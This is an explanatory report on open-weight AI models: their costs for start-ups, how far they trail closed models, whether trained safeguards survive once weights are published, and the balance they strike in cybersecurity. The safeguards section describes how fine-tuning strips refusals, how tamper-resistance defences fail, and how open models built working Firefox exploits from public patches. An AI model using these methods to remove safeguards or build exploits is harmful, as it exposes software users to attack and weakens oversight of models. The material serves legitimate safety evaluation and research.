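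| Paid alternative | Price p per million tokens | Break-even use per month |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's closed Muse Spark | $1.25 | 16.7 billion tokens |
| MiMo-V2.5 from a hosting company | $0.14 | 222 billion tokens |
| Muse Spark, if Meta may use the customer's data | $0.10 | 400 billion tokens |

If an exchange takes 3,000 tokens and a summary 2,000, which are guesses, Airbnb processes about 22 billion tokens a month. At that volume, running its own server would be cheaper than paying full price for Muse Spark. Airbnb would need ten times that volume for its own server to be cheaper than a hosting company, and most start-ups use far less than Airbnb.

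In practice the threshold is higher. Processing 222 billion tokens a month means processing about 86,000 a second. One server probably couldn't manage that, so the company would have to rent more and F would rise. Hosting companies also keep their machines busy by serving many customers, while a start-up's own server may sit idle all night. A start-up that runs its own copy therefore usually needs a reason other than price, such as keeping its data in house or using a version it has fine-tuned.

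Critics can fairly conclude that most start-ups need cheap access more than they need the weights. But the hosting companies do need the weights, and competition among them brought the price of MiMo-V2.5 down to $0.14, so a start-up can benefit from open release without downloading a model.

The bottom row is the harder case for Meta's argument. The closed model there costs even less than the hosted open one because the customer also gives the provider data. Closed services can also speed up start-ups. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared American start-ups before and after the release of ChatGPT, a closed product. Those whose tasks were most exposed to AI became more productive, scaled faster and moved through funding rounds sooner, although they also cut jobs, mainly junior ones. Research on open weights mostly lacks this kind of before-and-after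 comparison.

### How far open models trail the frontier

A start-up that builds on open weights also gives up some capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days (about three months) earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days (about six months) behind. As recently as October, Meta had called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model.

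The lag grows by one day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December, although the model had not changed. Estimates from different weeks can therefore disagree even when the method is the same.

Other methods mostly give longer lags. Mozilla reports an average lag of about four months on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Mozilla's own estimate is 4.4 months. It uses data from the research group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by the time a skilled person needs.

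CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. On CAISI's scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten (NIST, 2026), so a model that solved half of a set of equally hard tasks would solve 91% of them with 400 more points. Raschka's estimate is for a different model, so it doesn't contradict CAISI's, but the choice of tests clearly matters. In cybersecurity, for example, Barry found a lag about twice as long as Raschka's overall figure (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

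It is less certain that the gap is closing. Nagle and Yue found that open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model on GPQA in the first half of 2024, 17 weeks in the second half and 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that open models caught up twice as fast in each new era of AI. They divided the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agentic work, and used different benchmarks for each because developers eventually master any popular benchmark, after which it no longer separates good models from better ones. In their account, a closed lab pulls ahead with a new method, and the others then work out how to copy it.

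Three eras give only two comparisons, which is weak evidence for a trend. Raschka's figures for lag at release show no steady decline. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier when Meta released it in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. On that measure, Meta was about as close to the frontier in 2024 as Moonshot is now.

A single score also hides large differences between tasks. On a test of work in a computer terminal, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8, according to Mozilla's comparison, which relies mostly on the developers' own results. On professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Claude's work about 63% of the time. On a test of finding several facts hidden in a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of them and DeepSeek V4-Pro found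 41%. A law firm searching thousands of pages would care much more about that difference than about a three-month lag on an index.

Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that public benchmarks miss many of the closed labs' most impressive improvements. If so, the indexes understate the lag. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they haven't released. The lag he measures, between released models, is the right one for a start-up choosing between products, but the unreleased models also matter to a company that hopes to overtake OpenAI.

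### Whether newcomers have become rivals

Moonshot has come close to the frontier, but other companies' open releases may not have helped it much. A newcomer can also catch up by hiring experienced researchers, reading scientific papers or training on the outputs of closed models.

The history of Z.ai, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, fits poorly with the idea that newcomers simply build on Meta's work. According to CAISI (2026), researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company in 2019, and it began releasing its GLM language models in March 2021, almost two years before the first LLaMA. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a valuation of $7 billion and was worth $65 billion by 17 July, so a company can publish its weights and still attract substantial capital. But its 2025 revenue was only $105 million, so the valuation mostly reflects investors' hopes for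 its future.

If the accusations of distillation are true, Artzi writes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". In that case, access to closed services may have helped the challengers catch up more than published weights did.

OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of all venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). But open models may limit what the two companies can charge. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Moonshot priced Kimi K3 well below the premium models it competed with. Interconnects expects a few closed labs to dominate the frontier, while open models create more value in total but spread it across many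 companies. That forecast seems plausible. If it is right, customers would get the cheap products Zuckerberg promised, but OpenAI would not face many new rivals.

Open models can also help start-ups as a group without giving any one of them an advantage. Impink and Wright (2025), in *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with open AI tools?*, compared matched software start-ups and found that those using generative AI in open product development raised about 15% less funding. The effect was strongest in markets where many similar companies did the same. Investors may see little point in backing a product that competitors can copy with the same free tools. But start-ups that aimed at broad markets and adopted a tool within six months of its release raised about 30% more. Funding is also an imperfect measure of success, since a company that spends less on AI may need less money.

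### Sponsors and licences

Meta's turn to closed models in April 2026 showed that start-ups depend on a sponsor for the next open model. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used data from Hugging Face to fit a statistical model of how developers choose how open to be. They estimate that the short-term benefits to a developer cover less than half of the short-term costs. Developers must therefore expect a longer-term gain, and that expectation can change. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

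A start-up's existing copy of a model loses value quickly when competitors get better models every few months, and switching to another model takes time. DoorDash told investigators that it would need about six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system.

But start-ups can now choose among open models from several companies. By the time Llama's share of scientific papers fell, Qwen's had already overtaken it. Competition also limits how far one company can raise its prices. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its prices for output tokens to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, according to Mozilla, but customers using a model with published weights can look for another host. Open weights therefore protect a start-up well against suddenly losing a model, but rather poorly against falling behind.

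Licences matter more as a company grows. Llama 2's limit of 700 million monthly users affected hardly any start-ups, but the House committee reports that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company could become large enough to need one just when its products depend most on the model. Start-ups can avoid the problem by choosing models under Apache 2.0, such as Muse Glimmer and Gemma 4, but these models are smaller.

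### A study that would isolate the effect

Closed models also became better and cheaper between 2023 and 2026, so a start-up that did well with an open model might have done equally well without one. A randomised trial could isolate the effect of having the weights. Before publishing a model, its developer could invite start-ups and research groups to apply, then give a random half the weights and computing credit. The other half would get hosted access to the same model and credit of equal value. Because both groups would have the same capability, a later difference in products launched, costs or published research would come from holding the weights.

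The developer would have to keep the weights private during the trial, or the second group would download them. After a year's delay, the model would be far behind the frontier when everyone else could get it. A delay of three or four months might be acceptable, since Meta already waits before publishing some models, but that is too short to learn which start-ups survive.

Researchers could also use a release that has already happened. Meta began selling access to Muse Spark in July 2026 and published the weights of a later version in October. A difference-in-differences study would compare companies that own enough hardware to run it (A) with similar companies that don't (B):

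effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

If the first group went from four new products a quarter to seven, and the second from four to six, the estimated effect would be one product a quarter. The method assumes both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which researchers could check against earlier quarters. The estimate would also understate the benefit, because companies without hardware can rent the open model from a host.

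Neither design would work well for studying rivalry at the frontier, because there are too few frontier developers to compare statistically and all of them can download a new open model on the day it comes out. Knowing whose weights, methods and model outputs each developer used in training would be more useful, but most developers keep that secret.

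## Whether safeguards survive once the weights are public

A developer's filters, monitoring and account bans run on its own servers, so they don't apply to copies of the model that other people run from published weights. Two kinds of protection can be built into the weights. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a virus may still contain that information, so an attacker only has to change its behaviour. If the model never learned the subject, the attacker has to teach it, which requires good material.

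Developers can also publish a filter alongside the weights. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that anyone can trivially switch the filter off, but argues that such filters are still worth having because they prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated users and help honest companies build safer products.

### How easily refusals come off

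Researchers had shown by 2023 that a little further training could remove a language model's refusals and leave its abilities almost intact. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 explanation by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually puts a "wrapper" around a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. More fine-tuning can remove the wrapper. In August 2025, UK AISI wrote that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes were still enough to undo the existing methods of making a model resist tampering.

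*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test so far, attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways and tuned each attack separately to each model. It scored the altered models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that condition, the results would have exaggerated the danger. For example, one Qwen model became very compliant, but its knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%, so it would have been little help to a criminal.

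Even with the condition, at least one attack pushed every model above 0.74. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, but larger ones did no better in a preliminary test. A Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93 under an attack that took the 8-billion-weight version to 0.83. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, so an honest company can damage a model's safeguards without noticing.

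People do use models without refusals. In the January 2026 Reuters story *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, Vicens reports that researchers found thousands of servers running open models outside the big platforms' controls, and that guardrails had been removed from hundreds of those models. The count doesn't show what the owners were doing, and some people remove refusals simply because the model turns down innocent questions.

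### What government testers found in 2026

An attacker may not need to tamper with the model. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, downloaded Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. It held up fairly well against publicly known trick prompts, which often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on real software flaws, without any malicious framing, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

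GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a nonprofit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI's results probably differ because its 30 requests stated a bad purpose and SaferAI's tasks may not have. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 that July, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations either (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). An article in Just Security describes even weaker safeguards in a DeepSeek model, which complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams.

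Some of this permissiveness may be deliberate. Security staff also need to build attacks to test their own systems, and Hugging Face turned to open models in 2026 because closed ones refused to analyse an attack on it.

CAISI describes its results as a lower bound, because they measure only what a user can get by prompting. It didn't test any version of GLM-5.2 without its trained refusals. The assessments therefore compare how cautious the models are as released, and a government cannot use them to judge whether one model's caution is harder to remove than another's.

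### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the most dangerous version of the model that an attacker could produce. Developers had usually reported how often a new open-weight model refused unsafe prompts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that this tests only the version the developer publishes. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train gpt-oss further but could not build a similar model from scratch.

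OpenAI's researchers worked on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. Further training brought its refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0% without harming its general abilities. They then trained it to be as good as possible at biology and, separately, at hacking. They measured the results against the level OpenAI calls "High", which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model below that level, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

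In biology the training made a large difference on some tests. On long written questions about biological threats, the published model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the human experts' score of about 20%. The gain came from removing the refusals. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by a single point. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which the altered model roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model.

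In cybersecurity the training achieved very little. The altered model did slightly better on professional hacking puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error. Neither it nor o3 could break into any of five simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. It mostly failed through general mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

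OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that even OpenAI's best training methods had not brought gpt-oss up to the High level. OpenAI justified the release by citing that conclusion and the similar biology scores of other open models. Its case therefore depended on gpt-oss being too weak to be very dangerous, and OpenAI never argued that the model's refusals would survive the release of its weights.

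That was an honest basis for a decision, and a better one than counting refusals, but it will stop holding as models improve. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level, and wrote that developers would then probably need new methods to keep releasing weights safely.

The researchers did not give the Chinese models the same hostile training, so the study overstates how much of an advance gpt-oss was on them. The study may also understate what a patient attacker could achieve, because the researchers had limited training data and simple tools, and didn't try putting back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training.

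### Training a model to resist tampering

If refusals come off because fine-tuning is easy, a developer could try to make fine-tuning harder. The best-known attempt is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced. During safety training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, measures how dangerous the result is, and adjusts the original weights so that the attack works less well. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

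E(θ) + λ × (average over simulated attacks a of H(a(θ)))

Here E(θ) is the model's error on ordinary tasks, a(θ) is the weights after attack a, H measures how well the attacked model does on dangerous tasks, and λ sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for protection.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 26 attackers in biology and 24 each in chemistry and cybersecurity. Most attacks lasted 500 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. TAR did much better than earlier safeguards, most of which failed. But its protection was uneven against forms of fine-tuning that need less computing power and against some training settings that the simulated attackers had not used. This may be because the formula rewards the developer for defeating only the attacks included in the average, and a real attacker can choose others.

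TAR did worse in later tests. O'Brien and colleagues decided against using it after two other groups found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models write less fluently. Hossain and colleagues found that TAR lowered one Llama model's worst harm score from 0.88 to about 0.76. But even before any attack, the protected model answered only about 18% of the general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 45% for the unprotected one. Some of the drop came from not following the answer format, but most of it came from wrong answers.

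Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences, including TAR, to three models and attacked them all again. No defence withstood the full set of attacks, but some helped against a deliberately weak attack that used little training and only 2% harmful data. One of them, Booster, cut a Qwen model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 after some tuning. This could be valuable to a company that fine-tunes a closed model for its customers, since it can limit how long they train and what data they use, whereas a developer that has published the weights can't.

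Inventors of defences also tend to overestimate them. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers found that the best defences withstand only several hundred.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, who work at UK AISI, the University of Oxford and the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous biology by filtering its training data. They made a list of terms from about 24,000 papers on dual-use biology and searched the data for documents that contained at least two of them. The strictest version of the filter removed every such document, about 8% of the main training data. A gentler version used a small language model to check the flagged documents in the last phase of training and keep the harmless ones. Filtering increased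 the computing required by less than 1%.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without the filter, and tested them on fairly harmless biology related to weapons. Without a list of possible answers to choose from, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their other abilities did not suffer. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, for about 10,000 steps. The filter's effect still held, after more than ten times as much hostile training as the best defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly broke those other defences, but it didn't bring the knowledge back in the filtered models.

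This is the strongest evidence that any safeguard can survive publication, but the attack was cheap. It took 17 hours on two data-centre chips. At an assumed rent of $4 an hour per chip, the computing cost about $136. The attacker OpenAI imagined had several thousand times as much to spend. O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps is not a lot, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect the training material to be the main obstacle. A set of fairly harmless substitute documents and test questions cost its makers more than $200,000, and dangerous material would presumably be harder to produce.

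A filtered model can also use what it reads. When the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer, it answered well. They argue that a model adds little in such cases, since a person who can find the passage could read it too. This argument is convincing for a single fact but less so for a hundred technical papers, which a capable model could explain to a beginner. Meta's Muse Spark Open accepts a million tokens at once, or roughly a hundred papers.

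Circuit breaking, a kind of safety training that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, did stop the models from using such passages, and it worked best when combined with filtering. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages.

Filtering training data seems to work for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. It doesn't reliably remove general tendencies, such as a willingness to write abuse. It is probably also a poor fit for hacking, because much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming skill, which a useful coding model needs too.

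Removing only part of the biology data from a model's training set may achieve nothing, because the model can still learn the subject from the rest. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out the most hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of several other kinds of biology data. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved, and found no sign that gpt-oss knew less biology.

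### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering forces the developer to give up the knowledge too, although vaccine researchers might need it and pay for it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), which Amodei cited in Anthropic's July 2026 statement, describes a way to avoid this loss by putting dangerous knowledge into separate parts of the model that the developer can remove. The researchers work mostly at the company AE Studio and at Anthropic.

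Roland and colleagues added several small modules to each layer of an ordinary language model, one for each sensitive subject. The output of the layer for an input x becomes

core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always changes, but the core changes only some of the time. This builds on a technique for steering what each part of a model learns, from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*. By the end of training most of the virology should be in its own module. The developer can delete that module from the files it publishes and keep the complete model for hospitals and laboratories it trusts.

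Roland and colleagues scored a model's knowledge of a subject by how far through its training an ordinary model must get to predict text on that subject equally well, so 0.6 means 60% of the way. In a trial with children's stories, a small model scored 0.61 on a topic after they removed the module for it, while a model that had never seen the topic scored 0.65. Both scores are high because most of what a small model learns from any text is ordinary English. Models with 800 million weights gave similar results for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code.

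The method also worked better than filtering when labels were imperfect, which matters because nobody can label the whole internet correctly. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, filtering left in much of the unwanted material, and the score on removed subjects rose to 0.85. With modules the score was 0.60, apparently because a module that has begun to specialise in virology also learns most of the unlabelled virology.

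The gap between removed and retained subjects grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the largest model had only 5 billion weights, and Muse Spark Open has about 160 times as many. The hostile fine-tuning was also very mild. It used about half a million tokens, one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more resources to recover some of the knowledge, even from a filtered model. They don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they measured how well models predict text, not whether anyone could use them to do harm. Amodei fairly called this work promising, but it is far from enough to justify a release at the frontier.

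Modules have little advantage over good filtering for a developer that wants only one public model, but they become attractive when the developer wants several versions. Roland and colleagues got five versions from a single training run, at a fifth of the cost of filtering and training five times.

### Closed models fail too

UK AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested, including closed ones, but some are much harder to get past than others. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a 40-fold difference in the expert time needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart, for some kinds of malicious request. Nobody has shown a comparable improvement in how well the safeguards of open-weight models withstand fine-tuning.

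Closed models lose much of this advantage if customers can fine-tune them. FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tunable versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku lost their safeguards about as readily as DeepSeek's open model. Further training can therefore remove trained refusals whether or not the weights are public, but publishing the weights makes access to that training unlimited and permanent.

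A closed developer can respond to misuse that gets through its safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that used Claude for hacking, fraud and other purposes between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it disrupted each one and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. These are only the cases it caught, so they don't show how often monitoring fails.

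The closest evidence to a direct comparison of open and closed models comes from UK AISI, which ran 20,000 tests on 14 language models using long tasks that imitated the steps of real fraud and cybercrime. MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) reports that "uncensored" open-weight models posed a higher risk than closed models with guardrails, but that text-based models gave little practical help with fraud. In early 2026, removing safeguards therefore increased the risk of these crimes, but the risk was still fairly low.

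Safeguards can also make a stronger model less useful to a criminal than a weaker one. When UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American closed models, they switched off the closed models' outer filters to measure their full ability, and Kimi K3 scored well below them. The public gets the closed models with the filters on. In SaferAI's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that the testers couldn't finish the hacking benchmark, while GLM-5.2 refused nothing.

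### A test of durability

Researchers have attacked these safeguards with such different budgets that their results are hard to compare.

| Safeguard | Largest model | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in gpt-oss | 120 billion weights | Seven-figure computing budget assumed | Refusals fell to nearly 0% |
| Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), retested | 8 billion | 40 tuned attempts for each type of attack | Harm score about 0.76, against 0.88 without it |
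| Data filtering | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens | Resisted, unless the attacker also supplied text |
| Removable modules | 5 billion | About 0.5 million tokens | Resisted about as well as filtering |

A better test would start from what a plausible attacker could spend. Let θ be the weights that the developer wants to publish, a(θ) the weights after an attack a, and D the dangerous ability of the result when the user also has web search and a pile of relevant documents. The safeguard is durable enough for release if

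D(a(θ)) < L for every attack a that costs at most B

where B is the attacker's budget, including the cost of experts and training material, and L is the highest level of ability that would be acceptable in public. Nobody can try every attack, so a pass only means that the testers did not find one that worked. B should therefore be well above what the developer expects attackers to spend, because it cannot recall the model if somebody finds a cheaper method later.

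Test results would be more useful if they showed how dangerous a model becomes at each level of spending, rather than a single pass or fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's refusals disappear after $100 of training, but its dangerous knowledge of biology returns only after $2 million, most of it paid to experts who write the training material. The refusals would then protect against almost nobody, while the removal of the biology knowledge would stop a lone criminal but not a government.

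The testers should be outsiders with full access to the weights, free to use methods that the developer did not train against. UK AISI rates such audits as one of the two most important measures for open-weight models, along with filtering the training data. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point wants tests, before any open release, of how well refusals resist removal, and complains that developers mostly test safety in private against standards they set themselves. The testers should also attack an unprotected copy to confirm that their methods work, and should count an attack as successful only if the model remains useful afterwards.

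A second team with the same budget should then attack the same model through a closed service, with its filters, monitoring and bans in place. The difference between the two teams' results would show how much protection the developer gives up by publishing the weights. Both sides of the debate now have to guess at that difference. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open, for example, has no figures for how much of the model's extra safety training survives an attack.

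When Z.ai found in August 2026 that its new model GLM-5.3 was very good at exploiting security flaws, it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks may be enough to improve refusals, which are the easiest safeguard to remove, but it is far too short to filter the training data and retrain a frontier model. A developer that wants to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model therefore has to decide to do so before training starts.

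## Whether open weights help attackers or defenders in computer security

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August 2026, after its two-week delay. The model can find flaws in software and build working attacks on them with little human help. Security teams can use that skill to repair their own systems and criminals can use it to break into other people's, so a high score on a hacking test doesn't show who gains from a release. Zuckerberg expects people to be safer if everyone has such tools, while Amodei thinks it is at least as likely that they would be less safe.

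### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people could already do with closed models, earlier open models and other tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing it, to be worked through separately for each kind of misuse:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
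2. Establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could build new defences against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven published studies of misuse and found that only one covered them all. They then assessed automated searches for software flaws themselves and judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers already had free tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs until it crashes. Defenders could use the same tools, and the researchers knew of no criminal who had successfully used an open model to find software flaws. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence would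 not change dramatically as models improved.

That verdict is now out of date. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but researchers elsewhere have since shown the same thing. The six steps are still useful, mainly because they require people to say what they are comparing a release with. GLM-5.3 adds a great deal compared with the tools of 2024. It adds less when the comparison includes closed models that criminals can also misuse, and even less when it includes GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download.

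Small increases in risk can also add up, which was the weakness in OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss. If, hypothetically, each of ten releases lets attackers succeed 7% more often than the previous one did, by the tenth they succeed almost twice as often as before the first (1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1.97). Assessors can measure the total increase by also comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as everything people could download in January 2026. However, the tenth developer couldn't use that comparison to determine whether withholding its model would do any good.

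### How far open models trail in hacking

In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a website or working out what a compiled program does. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested models on a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On this test GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

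AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The simulated network had no staff looking for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test is better evidence of how the models compare than of how they would do against a well-defended company. Lyptus Research, using 291 tasks, estimated a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder.

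Barry's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag is probably no longer than AISI's when both are measured the same way. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 of March (157) and GPT-5.5 of April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch counted back from October, whereas AISI compares release dates. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so AISI's method would give a lag of only four or five months. Some of the scores also come from just a few tests, so a difference of a month or two may not mean much.

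Open models were also much cheaper to run. AISI estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, based on the developers' advertised prices and tasks that both models solved every time. Low cost matters most to an attacker who tries thousands of targets and expects most attempts to fail, but it also helps a volunteer with no budget who wants to check a large free program for flaws.

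### What the lag is worth to defenders

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders can use the best closed model to find and repair flaws before criminals can download a model of equal skill. Let L be the number of months before open models match a new closed model, and D the number of months a system's owner needs to repair it. Both start on the day the closed model comes out. The system's exposure to attackers with open models, in months, is then roughly

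max(0, D − L)

The table illustrates this with Epoch's lag of six to seven months. The weekly browser update is real, and the other two repair times are invented.

| System | Repair time (D) | Exposure if L = 6 | Exposure if L = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser with weekly updates | About 0.25 months | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital records system that staff can rarely shut down | 9 months | 3 months | 2 months |
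| Security camera that nobody updates, replaced after five years | 60 months | 54 months | 53 months |

A longer lag helps the hospital most. The browser's makers finish in time either way, and an extra month makes little difference to a camera that stays vulnerable for more than four years. Cameras are a realistic worry. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes a commentator who expects cheap open hacking tools to do the most damage to cameras, door controls and building systems, because owners often lose track of these devices and seldom update them.

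The calculation assumes that defenders use the closed model at once and find every flaw an attacker would find. But Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, so most hospitals had to wait for their suppliers to act. If the hospital in the table starts its repairs four months late, its exposure at a six-month lag rises from three months to seven. The formula also leaves out criminals who misuse closed models during the lag. However, it assumes that attackers switch to each new open model on the day it comes out, which probably overstates the exposure.

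In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. Uren (2026) went too far in concluding that progress in open models had made the debate about withholding Mythos moot, because a few months' delay greatly helps anyone who can finish most repairs within half a year, though it does little for others.

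### When a repair shows attackers the flaw

The formula's most serious omission is that attackers can use a repair to find the flaw it fixes. Open-source projects publish corrected code before most users receive the update, and anyone who compares the old code with the new can see what was wrong. Security specialists call the interval between publication and update the patch gap, and exploiting it used to take scarce expertise.

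In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this. They gave the model up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each version of the Firefox browser came out. It built a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A Firefox user who opened the attacker's web page would have lost a file of the attacker's choosing, without clicking on anything.

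Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers had spent more than $100,000 on the whole Firefox project, including building a realistic test environment, so a first-time attacker would pay far more than $1,000. But once somebody has built the set-up, others can copy it.

The Firefox attacks show that a browser with weekly updates can still be exposed, although its exposure under the formula is zero. If Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes a fix a full week before shipping it, and GLM-5.3 needs 12 to 48 hours to build the attack, users are vulnerable for five to six and a half days. This can happen again with every fix.

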